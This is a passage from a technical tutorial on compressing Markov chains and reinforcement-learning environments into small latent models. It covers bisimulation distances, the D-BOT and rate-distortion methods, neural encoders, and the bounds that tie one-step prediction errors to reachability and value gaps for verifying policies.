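The best small model does not always come from merging states. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018), in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, asked which chain with at most k states has the smallest label distance to a given chain. In one example, with k = 5, only one pair of states is less than 1 apart, so it is the natural pair to merge. Any model that merges them is at least ¼ away from the original, but another five-state model is only 1/6 away.

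A second example, with no discount, shows how far even the best model can be from the original when its size is tightly limited. A process has to complete three steps to reach its goal, and at each step it fails with probability 0.21. It has five states: three working states, the goal and the failure. A model with three states can keep only one working state, so it cannot represent how many steps are complete. In the best such model, the working state repeats with probability 0.759, fails with probability 0.21 and reaches the goal with probability 0.031. Its distance from the original is 0.49.

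This model also predicts success poorly. It reaches the goal with probability 0.13, compared with 0.79³, or 0.49, for the original. Another three-state model could match that probability exactly by moving to the goal with probability 0.49 and failing otherwise, but it would get the timing wrong. The metric covers all properties at once, so the closest model overall can be a bad choice for checking a particular property.

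Bacci and colleagues proved that a closest model always exists, and that deciding whether it lies within a given distance is NP-hard. They also wrote the search as an optimization problem, but it contains products of unknowns, and the solvers they tried failed on chains with more than five states. They therefore developed a faster heuristic that improves a model step by step but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

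### Gradient descent on the distance

*Differentiable Bicausal Optimal Transport* (D-BOT), which Calo and colleagues introduced in 2026, also improves a model step by step. It needs only sampled transitions from the target process, not the transition probabilities. The policy is fixed, so both the target and the model are Markov chains. The method estimates the distance between them and computes a gradient for reducing it.

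The estimate comes from Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*. As in the 2024 linear program, the main variables μ(x, y, x′, y′) are the discounted frequencies with which a joint run moves from the pair (x, y) to the pair (x′, y′), where x is a target state and y a model state. The program minimizes the sum of μ(x, y, x′, y′) · |r(x) − r(y)| under three constraints:

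Σ over x′, y′ of μ(x, y, x′, y′) = (1 − γ) · ν₀(x, y) + γ · Σ over x̂, ŷ of μ(x̂, ŷ, x, y)  
Σ over y′ of μ(x, y, x′, y′) = ν_X(x, x′) · λ_X(y | x)  
Σ over x′ of μ(x, y, x′, y′) = ν_Y(y, y′) · λ_Y(x | y)

The first constraint makes the joint run leave each pair of states as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting, where ν₀ is the starting distribution. In the second constraint, ν_X(x, x′) is the discounted frequency of the transition from x to x′ in the target process, and λ_X(y | x) is the probability that the model is in y when the target is in x. This constraint makes the target follow its own transition frequencies, whatever state the model is in. The third constraint does the same for the model. The minimum is the reward version of the bisimulation metric, including the factor (1 − γ).

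The 2024 program contains the transition probabilities, so a solver that worked one sample at a time would need to draw next states from any state it chose, which is rarely possible with a real system. The new program contains only the frequencies ν_X and ν_Y. We can sample from ν_X by running the process from its initial state, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, and keeping the last transition.

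Calo and colleagues solve the new program with an algorithm called SOMCOT, which gives each constraint a weight that penalizes violations. In every iteration, it draws one transition from each process, shifts the frequencies towards pairings that add less to the penalized objective, and adjusts the weights to penalize the remaining violations. The estimated distance is computed from the frequencies averaged over all iterations.

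To reach an accuracy of ε, SOMCOT needs on the order of n_X·n_Y·(n_X + n_Y) / ((1 − γ)²ε²) iterations for n_X target states and n_Y model states. With 25 and 5 states, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, this is 150 million iterations, up to an unstated constant factor. In an experiment with 10 and 50 states, the algorithm recovered the correct matching of states after far fewer iterations, at most 100,000. But because the constant is unstated, we cannot turn the estimate into a numerical upper bound on the distance, which a safety guarantee would need.

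The second part of D-BOT is the gradient. The model's parameters θ affect the linear program only through ν_Y in the third constraint. If α_Y is the price on that constraint, the gradient of the distance is

∇d = −Σ over x, y, y′ of λ_Y(x | y) · α_Y(x, y, y′) · ∇ν_Y(y, y′)

At the optimum, small changes in the other variables do not affect the distance to first order, so the gradient can be computed without differentiating through SOMCOT's iterations. The remaining derivative, ∇ν_Y, is easy to compute because ν_Y(y, y′) is the model's transition probability from y to y′ times the discounted frequency of visiting y, which solves a system of n_Y linear equations.

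In the earlier example, A fails with probability 0.01 per step and its model B with probability 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the reward distance is 0.070 and its derivative with respect to B's failure probability is about 6.5. Lowering that probability from 0.020 to 0.019 therefore reduces the distance by about 0.0065.

The full algorithm is a loop:

1. Choose the number of model states and some initial transition probabilities.
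2. Run SOMCOT on transitions from the target and the current model.
3. Compute the gradient from SOMCOT's prices and take a small step that reduces the distance.
4. Return to step 2, starting SOMCOT from its previous values to save time.

The loop also produces an encoder without extra computation, since λ_X(y | x) gives the probability of each model state y for a target state x. Choosing the most probable y for each x turns this encoder into an ordinary embedding function.

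Calo and colleagues compressed a 25-state chain, made of five blocks of five identical states, to five states at γ = 0.95. The distance fell to nearly zero, and the encoder assigned each block to its own model state. The distance stayed large with fewer than five model states. With more than five, it was as small as before, and the encoder left the extra states unused. So when a process has an exact small model, the user only needs to guess an upper bound on that model's size.

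This was an easy test because each block had its own reward and the model states had matching rewards from the start, so the states could be grouped by reward alone. The 2025 experiment with 10 and 50 states was harder in this respect, since its cost function distinguished only the first and last of the ten underlying states, but the smaller chain was given in advance. Neither experiment tested whether the method can learn a small model while discovering groups that differ only in their futures.

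D-BOT is limited mainly by the number of states it can handle. SOMCOT stores a number for every combination of two target states and two model states, so memory and time per iteration grow as n_X²·n_Y². The 25-to-5 compression needs 15,625 numbers. Reducing the 512-state CartPole model to 64 states would need about a billion, or 8.6 GB at eight bytes each, and reducing the 14-bit LunarLander model to 512 states would need about 560 terabytes. Calo and colleagues put the limit of their implementation at a few hundred states.

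A continuous target would first have to be divided into cells. Calo and colleagues did this in 2025 for a pendulum under a fixed policy, and compared it with copies that had various strengths of gravity. The estimated distance was smallest for the copy with the correct gravity, but both processes had been divided into cells, so the estimate leaves out any error from dividing them.

The search can also stop at a model that is only locally best, and stopping SOMCOT early makes the gradient inaccurate. The experiments used a softmax for the transition probabilities, so the model would always give a permanent failure state some probability of recovering.

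### Choosing how much detail to keep

D-BOT needs the user to choose a number of states. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, instead puts a price on detail. *Rate-distortion theory* studies how many bits a compressed signal needs for a given level of error. Rosas applies it to states and actions by minimizing

(bits about the state) + λ · (bits about the action) + β · (average distortion)

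The distortion is a bisimulation-type distance between an original state-action pair and the pair that represents it after compression. A larger β gives a more detailed model. The weight λ, unrelated to the encoder in D-BOT, sets how strongly the method compresses actions. The encoder is *soft*, meaning it can assign one state to several codes with different probabilities.

Rosas also gives a rule for increasing β. The error in the estimated value of a state is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a *learning error*, from solving the small model imperfectly, and an *abstraction error*, from using the small model at all. So the method starts with a coarse model and refines it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. (With the factor (1 − γ) in the metric, the abstraction error has to be divided by (1 − γ)² instead.)

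Rosas tested the method on three small tasks with known probabilities: walking through four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. The table shows the effective size of the first model whose policy performed optimally, as a share of the original number of state-action pairs. It also shows two kinds of exact merging, one that keeps action names and one that matches actions by their effects.

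| Task | State-action pairs | Exact, same actions | Exact, matched actions | Rate-distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The savings come from different places. In Four Rooms the method mostly compresses states, in Taxi mostly actions, and in DoorKey both.

These percentages do not measure how large a table a model checker would need. The effective size is 2 to the power of the number of bits, so rare codes add little to it. If one code covers 99% of the visits and 99 others share the remaining 1%, the effective size is about 1.1, but a model checker still has to store 100 states.

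Rare states also contribute little to the average distortion. If the largest possible distance is 1, a hazardous state that makes up one visit in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the average, even if its code represents a safe state. The models in the table are smaller than the exact ones partly because they leave out differences that do not affect the optimal policy. Someone checking the failures of an existing policy may need those differences.

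### Neural encoders that imitate the metric

All the methods so far list the target's states. For camera images or continuous measurements, researchers usually train a neural encoder so that distances between codes match bisimulation distances. Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced an influential version in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. For two sampled states s and t, the encoder φ minimizes a loss that Shimizu and Tomizuka (2024), in *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control*, restate. With the factor (1 − γ), it is

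( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ − (1 − γ) · |r_s − r_t| − γ · W₂(P̂(φ(s)), P̂(φ(t))) )²

Here r_s and r_t are the observed rewards, and P̂ is a learned model that predicts a distribution over next codes. The loss is zero when the distance between the two codes equals the right-hand side of the metric's fixed-point equation. Training resembles the exact iterative calculation, except that a network replaces the table of distances.

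W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root. It has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions, so Zhang and colleagues made P̂ Gaussian. This choice can badly distort the distance when the outcomes are distinct events. Suppose the code is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, and two states fail with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between their next codes is 0.01, but the W₂ distance between Gaussians with the same means and standard deviations is 0.042, more than four times as large. The Gaussian formula can also underestimate the distance, since it gives zero for two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes.

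Using observed rewards causes another error. If a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1, two visits to the same state will differ in reward half the time. The average reward difference is then ½, although the true distance from the state to itself is zero.

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) avoided the transport problem in *MICo* by drawing the two next states independently. The resulting distance is easy to estimate from samples and is an upper bound on the metric, but the bound can be loose. In the failure example with γ = 0.9, the MICo distance from state A to itself is 0.14 (including the factor (1 − γ)), twice the true distance between A and B.

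Shimizu and Tomizuka's BS-MPC adds a bisimulation loss to TD-MPC, an agent that plans with a learned latent model. BS-MPC's latent model predicts a single next code, so computing the bisimulation distance doesn't require solving a transport problem, but the model cannot represent random transitions. In one of their tests, TD-MPC's performance collapsed after 4 million training steps while BS-MPC kept improving. BS-MPC also kept working with irrelevant images in the background. These results are about reward, so they don't show how accurate the distances are.

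Shimizu and Tomizuka also restate a bound by Zhang and colleagues for a finite model made by grouping states within distance ε. If the metric uses the same γ as the rewards, the best achievable return in the finite model differs from that in the original by at most (2ε + 2L)/(1 − γ)², where L is the largest mismatch between code distance and true distance over all pairs of states. Even with a perfect encoder (L = 0) and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 at γ = 0.9, where returns can be at most 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 200, twice the largest possible return. Training reduces only the average mismatch on sampled pairs, so L remains unknown.

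### Collapse when rewards are rare

An encoder trained this way can collapse and give almost every state the same code. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, explain why this happens when rewards are rare. With the factor (1 − γ), no two states can be further apart than the largest difference in reward. If the training data contain no rewards, the loss is lowest when all codes are identical. A reward many steps away also adds little to the distance. At γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a single reward of 1 after 100 steps is only 0.004 away from one that never leads to a reward.

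Merging states that never earn a reward is correct for predicting rewards but can be disastrous for safety, because one of those states may soon lead to a failure. Using labels instead of rewards helps only if the training data contain some failures, since it works by keeping differently labelled states at distance 1.

Liang and colleagues replace the observed rewards with samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor is Gaussian, with a minimum amount of noise, and it learns from rewards summed over several steps. The sums carry information about nearby future rewards back to earlier states. The noise prevents collapse by guaranteeing that distances stay above zero on average, even where no rewards occur. But it carries no information about which states differ, and it makes the distances less accurate. Two independent samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 differ by 0.11 on average,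 even if they come from the same state.

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) drops the reward term so that the model can plan for new goals without rewards. The method starts with a pretrained image encoder that divides each image into 196 patches, and it compresses the 384 numbers for each patch to 32. Without rewards, the fixed-point equation becomes d = γ · W_d, and its only bounded solution is zero for all pairs. To keep the codes from collapsing to a single point, the method adds a second loss that forces them to vary. This loss leaves out the directions in which the pretrained codes vary most, because these mainly reflect the background.

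The resulting model, JEPA-Bisim, performs well when backgrounds change. In a maze task with the original background, it reached the goal in 78% of trials, against 80% for DINO-WM, the model it builds on. Over five kinds of visual change, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 21.5% on average, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%, or only about one trial in 50. On a pushing task with little training data, JEPA-Bisim did worse than DINO-WM on the original background (36% against 48%) but better on average after the changes (about 33% against 25%).

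The training removes much of the irrelevant detail, as intended. However, the distances between codes now depend largely on the loss that keeps them apart, and a distance of 0.1 no longer limits how much two failure probabilities can differ.

### Why a compact continuous code is not enough

A code of 32 numbers is compact for a planner, but the model still has infinitely many states because each number is continuous. The simplest way to make it finite is to divide each number's range into cells. Even two cells per number give 4.3 billion combinations. JEPA-Bisim has 32 numbers for each of its 196 patches, or 6,272 in total, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ combinations.

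Most of these combinations never occur, so we could group only the codes that appear in the data, but we would still need to find the transition probabilities. Codes in the same cell can lead to different cells, so a cell's transition probabilities depend on where in the cell the process tends to be, which depends on how it got there. A table with one row per cell has to average over these cases, which adds an error that the encoder's training loss did not measure.

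Another problem is that the latent models in BS-MPC and JEPA-Bisim predict a single next code instead of a distribution. For a given starting code and sequence of actions, such a model always predicts failure or never does, even if the real failure probability is 0.01. Estimating the probabilities would require going back to the data and counting transitions between cells. Delgrange and colleagues instead train an autoencoder that produces binary codes and transition probabilities from the start.

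## Bounding the behavioural difference by one-step prediction errors

An autoencoder with binary codes gives us a finite latent MDP, but we still need to know how far that model is from the target process. We can't compute the bisimulation distance directly when the target is continuous and unknown (see the second section).

It is much easier to check the latent MDP one step at a time. We run the policy on the cart, encode the states before and after each step, and compare what happened with what the latent MDP predicted. The proof gives an explicit upper bound on the bisimulation distance in terms of these one-step errors, so the distance is small when the errors are small.

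### Reward loss and transition loss

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, defined two errors for each real state s and action a:

Reward error = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|  
Transition error = W(φP(s, a), P̄(φ(s), a))

A bar marks the latent MDP's version of a quantity. φP(s, a) is the distribution over codes that results from taking action a in state s of the real process and encoding the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, which equals total variation if every two different codes are at distance 1.

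DeepMDP uses the same actions in both processes. Delgrange and colleagues added the action embedding ψ, so the action *a* can also be a latent action here.

We can combine these errors into a single number in two ways. The *worst-case* losses are the largest errors over all states and actions. The *averaged* losses, L_R and L_P, are the expected errors when we draw the state and action from the policy's stationary distribution ξ, the long-run frequency with which the policy visits each state. Gelada and colleagues call these the global and local losses, respectively.

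The worst-case and averaged transition losses can be very different, because rare states contribute little to an average. If the latent MDP is completely wrong in a state that accounts for one in 10,000 visits and perfect elsewhere, the worst-case loss is 1 and the averaged loss is 0.0001.

Worst-case losses give stronger guarantees, but measuring them requires data from every part of the state space. Gelada and colleagues point out that such data is often unavailable, for example in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore. They add that it may be better to leave regions the policy rarely visits out of a small model. Averaged losses need only data from running the policy, and a neural network can be trained to reduce them with ordinary gradient descent.

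### Deriving the bound

Fix a policy that chooses actions from codes, and run it in both processes. Let V(s) be the expected discounted sum of rewards from the real state s, and V̄(z) the same sum from the code z in the latent MDP. Each value is the reward now plus γ times the expected value at the next step:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]  
V̄(φ(s)) = R̄(φ(s)) + γ · E[V̄(z′)]

Here s′ is the next real state and z′ is the next code in the latent MDP. To compare the two lines, we subtract the second from the first, and then add and subtract γ · E[V̄(φ(s′))], the latent value of the code of the *real* next state. This splits the difference V(s) − V̄(φ(s)) into three parts:

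Reward error: R(s) − R̄(φ(s))  
Next-state prediction error: γ · ( E[V̄(φ(s′))] − E[V̄(z′)] )  
Carried-over error: γ · E[ V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′)) ]

On average over ξ, the size of the first part is at most L_R.

The second part compares the averages of V̄ under two distributions over codes. Suppose V̄ changes by at most K_V per unit of distance between codes. Moving an amount of probability m over a distance x then changes the average of V̄ by at most K_V · m · x. W is the smallest total of m · x needed to turn one distribution into the other, so the second part is at most γ · K_V times the transition error. Averaged over ξ, this bound is γ · K_V · L_P.

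The third part is the original difference again, one step later and multiplied by γ. Let D be the average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| over states drawn from ξ. Stationarity means that if we draw s from ξ and let the policy take one step, s′ also has the distribution ξ. The average difference at s′ is therefore D as well, and we get

D ≤ L_R + γ · K_V · L_P + γ · D, so D ≤ (L_R + γ · K_V · L_P) / (1 − γ)

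With worst-case losses, D is the largest difference over all states. The average difference at s′ can't exceed it, so we can solve the recursion for D without assuming stationarity, and the same formula holds in every state. With averaged losses, we need stationarity. If we measured the losses on data from another policy, s′ would follow a different distribution from s, and D would not be the same number on both sides of the recursion.

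The worst-case bound is related to the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for two models with the same states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for rewards between 0 and 1, in which a transition error of ε in total variation adds γε/(1 − γ)² to the bound on the difference in value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasises that this term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the term for reward error grows only linearly. At γ = 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 allows a difference of 99 when the largest possible return is 100. DeepMDP's formula shows only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), but K_V can contain the other.

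Gelada and colleagues tested whether reducing the losses also reduces the real difference in value. In their DonutWorld task, an agent moves around a circular track and observes it as a 32 × 32-pixel image. They trained a latent model with two-dimensional codes, then compared the rewards of 1,000-step runs with the model's predictions for the same actions. The theoretical bound and the measured difference both fell during training. This was a favourable test because the task is deterministic and has a perfect two-dimensional description.

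### The Lipschitz constants

We can't determine K_V from the losses, and in a continuous latent space it can be very large. Gelada and colleagues illustrate this with two frames of the game Pong that differ only slightly in the position of the player's paddle, which can still reach the ball in one frame but not in the other. If the codes are as close as the frames, the value changes sharply over a tiny distance, and even a small transition error can cause a large error in value.

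We can bound K_V with two constants of the latent MDP under the policy. K_R is the largest difference in reward per unit of distance between codes, and K_P is the largest Wasserstein distance between next-code distributions per unit of distance. Two codes at distance 1 differ in reward by at most K_R. We can pair their next codes so that these are K_P apart on average, which adds at most γ · K_P · K_R, and so on:

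K_V ≤ K_R · (1 + γK_P + (γK_P)² + …) = K_R / (1 − γK_P)

The sum is finite only if K_P is below 1/γ. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if a model's one-step Wasserstein error is Δ and distances grow by a factor of at most K per step, the error after n steps is at most Δ · (1 + K + … + K^(n−1)). For n = 100, this bound is just under 10Δ at K = 0.9, 100Δ at K = 1 and about 138,000Δ at K = 1.1. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that this condition on K_P is a relatively strong assumption, but note that it is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time.

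A discrete latent MDP always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If any two different codes are at distance 1, no two distributions over codes are more than 1 apart, so K_P is at most 1. K_R is the largest difference in reward between two codes. Delgrange and colleagues note that both constants can be computed in polynomial time from the latent MDP, without more data from the target.

Their 2021 paper also gives a second formula for K_V, the largest absolute latent reward divided by 1 − γ, and uses the smaller of the two values. The second formula can be too small by a factor of up to 2 when rewards are both positive and negative. Suppose the target has a single state that earns ½ at every step, so its value at γ = 0.9 is 5. The latent MDP gives this state the correct reward but moves with probability 0.01 per step to a permanent state that earns −½. The latent value is 4.17, a difference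 of 0.83. The second formula gives K_V = 5 and a bound of 0.45, which is less than the actual difference. The first formula gives K_V = 9.17 and a bound of 0.83, which is exact. Using only the first formula is therefore safer when rewards have both signs. The bounds on discounted reachability don't depend on this choice.

### Bounds for discrete latent models

Gelada and colleagues proved that the worst-case losses also bound the bisimulation metric itself. They suspected that averaged losses would do so too, but thought that this would require generalizing the metric. In 2021 Delgrange and colleagues proved such bounds with the fixed-policy metric, for latent MDPs with discrete codes:

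| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average label distance between a state and its code | γL_P / (1 − γ) |
| Average reward distance between a state and its code | L_R + γL_P · K_R / (1 − γK_P) |
| Average gap in discounted reachability | γL_P / (1 − γ) |
| Label distance between two states s and t with the same code | γL_P / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)) |

The proof of the first bound again compares the two processes through the code of the real next state, whose distribution is φP(s). A state s and its code φ(s) have the same labels, so their label distance is γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, P(s) and P̄(φ(s)). By the triangle inequality, this Wasserstein distance is at most the distance from P(s) to φP(s) plus the distance from φP(s) to P̄(φ(s)).

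For the first of these, we can pair each real next state with its own code, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the average label distance between s′ and φ(s′), which is the carried-over error. For the second, label distances never exceed 1, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the transition error. Averaging over ξ gives D ≤ γL_P + γD, which rearranges to the bound in the table.

The reachability bound is simpler than the reward bound because it involves no reward prediction and has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). States with the target label have value 1 in both processes, so they contribute no error. Elsewhere the value is a discounted probability between 0 and 1, so we can use K_V = 1. The same bound holds for reaching a label while passing only through states with some other label, which covers questions such as whether the pole falls before the episode ends.

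The last row of the table concerns merged states, the main fault of the maze encoder in the first section. Two states that share a code are each close to that code, so they must be close to each other. Suppose a code covers two states, each making up 10% of visits, whose label distance is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the bound gives 0.5 ≤ 9 · L_P · 20, so the transition loss L_P must be at least 0.0028. A smaller loss would rule out this merger, though for rarer states it would have to be proportionally smaller.

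In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues restated the average bound in the simpler form (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ). This form follows from the earlier bounds because K_R and K_P are at most 1 when rewards span a range of 1, but it can be much looser. At γ = 0.99, a reward loss of 0.01 adds 1 to the simpler bound but only 0.01 to the original.

### What the bounds assume

The averaged bounds require the target process to be *ergodic*. Under any policy, an ergodic process keeps returning to all parts of its state space, and its visit frequencies settle to the same stationary distribution from every starting state. Without this assumption, the guarantee covers only the sets of states that the process can enter but never leave.

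In the failure example from the second section, A fails with probability 0.01 per step and its latent counterpart B with probability 0.02. In the long run the target spends all its time in the failed state, where the latent MDP's prediction is perfect. L_P and the averaged bound are therefore both 0, although the latent MDP's per-step failure probability is twice the target's.

The usual remedy is to restart the process. *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez) adds a reset to the environment to make it ergodic. Episodic tasks already have one, since each episode ends with a return to the start. If the failed state returns to A after one step, the target is in A for 100 of every 101 steps, and L_P becomes 0.0099. The specification must then refer to failure before the reset, which is why the CartPole model reserves one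 of its bits for the reset.

The second assumption is that rewards are bounded. Without it, D could be infinite, and we could not subtract γD from both sides of the recursion. Delgrange and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between −½ and ½. Any bounded reward can be rescaled this way, but the resulting bounds are in the new units, so we must convert them back before comparing them with actual returns.

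The third assumption is that a code carries the same labels as every state it represents. If φ gave a failed state the code of a safe one, the label distance between the failed state and its code would be 1, however well the model predicted the next code. If some states are safe and others are not, this assumption also excludes the trivial model with a single code, whose transition loss is always 0, because one code can't carry the labels of both. Copying the labels into reserved bits of the code satisfies the assumption, provided that a program can determine the labels from the measured state.

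All of these bounds compare the *same* policy in both processes. That policy must choose its actions from the code alone, so the bounds do not apply directly to the original neural network.

### How tight the bound is in the failure example

In the failure example, A and B differ by 0.01 in their chance of failing at the next step, and the failed states behave identically. The worst-case transition loss L_P is therefore 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the bound γL_P/(1 − γ) is 0.09, not far above the true gap of 0.070 in discounted failure probability. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99, while the true gap is 0.167.

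A bound of 0.99 is useless here. Starting from a state that has not failed, failure takes at least one step, so its discounted probability is at most γ, and any two such probabilities differ by at most γ, which is 0.99 in this case. The bound is uninformative whenever L_P is at least 1 − γ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires L_P to be at most about 0.0056 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.0005 at γ = 0.99.

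Lobel and Parr explain where the recursion loses accuracy. It allows a new error of ε at every step, even if earlier errors have already separated the two processes. Over a long run, the errors can then add up to more than the total probability of 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the probability that the two distributions have in common. By the same argument as for the 30-step runs in the first section, it is still at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. For discounted reachability, their result becomes

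Gap ≤ γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

This is the best possible bound that depends only on γ and ε. The gap equals the bound when, for example, the target never fails and the latent MDP fails with probability ε at every step.

Lobel and Parr proved their theorem for two models with the same states, but the argument also works for a state and its code if the transition error is at most ε in *every* state. An average error of ε isn't enough. Suppose a target alternates between two states and never fails, while the latent MDP predicts certain failure from one state and is right about the other. The average error is ½, and at γ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.818, but the average gap is 0.855.

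Computing K_P instead of assuming its worst-case value can also tighten the bound. We can encode failure as a reward of 1 in the failed state, so the reward distance bounds the gap. In the latent MDP, B stays in B with probability 0.98 while the failed state stays failed, so K_P is 0.98. The worst-case version of the reward bound is then 0.01γ/(1 − 0.98γ).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound, γL_P/(1 − γ) | 0.090 | 0.990 |
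| Lobel and Parr's bound | 0.083 | 0.497 |
| Reward bound with K_P = 0.98 | 0.076 | 0.332 |
| True gap | 0.070 | 0.167 |

The last improvement will rarely be available in larger models. K_P is the maximum over all pairs of codes, so it is 1 whenever two codes have no possible successors in common. The codes for a pole leaning far to the left and a pole leaning far to the right probably have none in common. With K_P = 1, the reward bound for this example is the same as the standard bound.

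### From an average to a single state

The averaged bounds limit the gap at a typical visit. If the average gap is at most 0.01, at most 10% of visits can be to states where the gap is 0.1 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. But a model checker usually computes the probability of failure from the initial state, so to use its answer we need a bound for that state.

Delgrange and colleagues obtain one by dividing by the state's visit frequency. If a state makes up a share ξ(s) of all visits, its gap contributes ξ(s) times the gap to the average, so

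Gap at s ≤ γL_P / ((1 − γ) · ξ(s))

Dividing by a state's share of visits increases the bound only slightly if the process visits that state often. In the failure example with a reset, A makes up 100/101 of visits, so the division brings the average bounds of 0.089 and 0.98 back to 0.09 and 0.99.

The initial state is usually much rarer. With a fixed reset state and episodes of 200 steps, it makes up one visit in 200, so its bound is 200 times the average bound. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses the same relation, with 1/ξ of the reset state equal to the average episode length. At γ = 0.99, a transition loss of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.0099 on average and 1.98 at the reset state. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 at the reset state would require a loss of about 0.0000025.

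Most of this factor is avoidable. Dividing by ξ(s) allows for the possibility that the whole average gap is concentrated in the reset state, with no gap anywhere else. That can't happen in a long episode unless the errors also occur at its start, because the gap at the reset state comes from prediction errors at the steps that follow. We can add up those errors directly by applying the recursion again and again from the reset state s₀, instead of averaging over ξ:

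Gap at s₀ ≤ γ · ( e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + … )

Here e_t is the expected transition error t steps after the start. The right-hand side is γ/(1 − γ) times an average of the transition errors in which earlier steps have more weight. If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, each step of an episode has weight 1/200 in the ordinary average. In the new average, its weight is at most (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²⁰⁰), counting all later episodes as well. The factor of 200 therefore shrinks to 200 · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²⁰⁰), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.9. (Such a process is strictly periodic, so it isn't ergodic in the full sense, but it still has a stationary distribution, which is all that the derivation needs.)

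With a loss of 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, the bound at the reset state falls from 1.98 to 0.023. One can avoid the remaining factor of 2.3 by measuring the weighted average directly, on runs that start from the reset state and stop after each step with probability 1 − γ.

Neither method helps with a state that the policy never visits. The latent MDP could predict anything there without changing L_P, and dividing by a frequency of zero gives no bound. In a continuous environment, nearly every individual state has frequency zero, even in regions that the policy visits often, because the chance that, for example, a cart returns to exactly the same position, speed and angle is usually zero. The pointwise bound and the bound on two states that share a code then apply only to special states, such as a fixed reset state.

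For other states, we can bound the average gap over a group. If the group makes up a share p of visits, its average gap is at most the overall average bound divided by p. Suppose we group states by their code. With 512 equally common codes, the bound for each code is 512 times the overall bound. For a code that covers one visit in 10,000, it is 10,000 times the overall bound, so at γ = 0.99, L_P would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05 within that code. A hazard that a good policy nearly always avoids is likely to have a code this rare.

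## Estimating the one-step errors from samples

The bounds depend on the reward loss L_R and the transition loss L_P, which are averages over a process with unknown probabilities. To estimate them, we run the policy and record transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the average prediction error over these records estimates L_R directly. L_P is harder to estimate because it compares two distributions, and each transition shows only one next state.

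### One outcome per state

Suppose that the latent MDP predicts "left" or "right" with probability ½ each from a given code. In one environment, every state with that code leads left or right with equal probability, so the prediction is exact and the transition error is 0. In another environment, half of these states always lead left and the other half always lead right, so the prediction is off by ½ in every state. But in both environments, half of the single transitions from this code go left and half go right.

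To distinguish the two, we would need several outcomes from the same state, but a continuous process almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearby states could substitute for repeats if they behaved alike, but the bounds don't rely on this. Delgrange and colleagues noted in 2021 that a direct estimate would need a *generative model*, a simulator that can draw many next states from any chosen state. Gelada and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where a single outcome is enough to determine the whole distribution.

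### An upper bound from single transitions

Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate a quantity that is at least as large as L_P. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, they compute

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a)

and average the results. If the latent MDP gave the observed next codes probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the estimate is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4. Each term is the probability that a random draw from the latent MDP differs from the code that actually followed. It is also the total variation between the latent prediction and a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed code.

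The true distribution φP(s, a) is a weighted average of such one-outcome distributions. By Jensen's inequality, the total variation between this average and the latent prediction is at most the average of the separate total variations. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when we average the outcomes before measuring the error.

In a deterministic environment there is only one outcome to average, so the upper bound equals L_P. In a random environment the bound can be much too high, because even a perfect model of a coin toss mispredicts individual tosses half the time. In the left-right example the bound is ½ in both environments, which is correct for the deterministic one, but the true loss in the random one is 0.

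The reward loss has the same problem if the reward depends on the next state. If a coin toss decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, a correct prediction of the expected reward, ½, is still off by ½ at every step.

If the simulator can return to a saved state, we can get a tighter bound by drawing several next states from each sampled state and comparing their frequencies with the latent prediction. In the random left-right environment, the average total variation is 0.25 with two draws per state, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with 100. Each average is still an upper bound on L_P, by the same argument as before.

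### How many steps are needed

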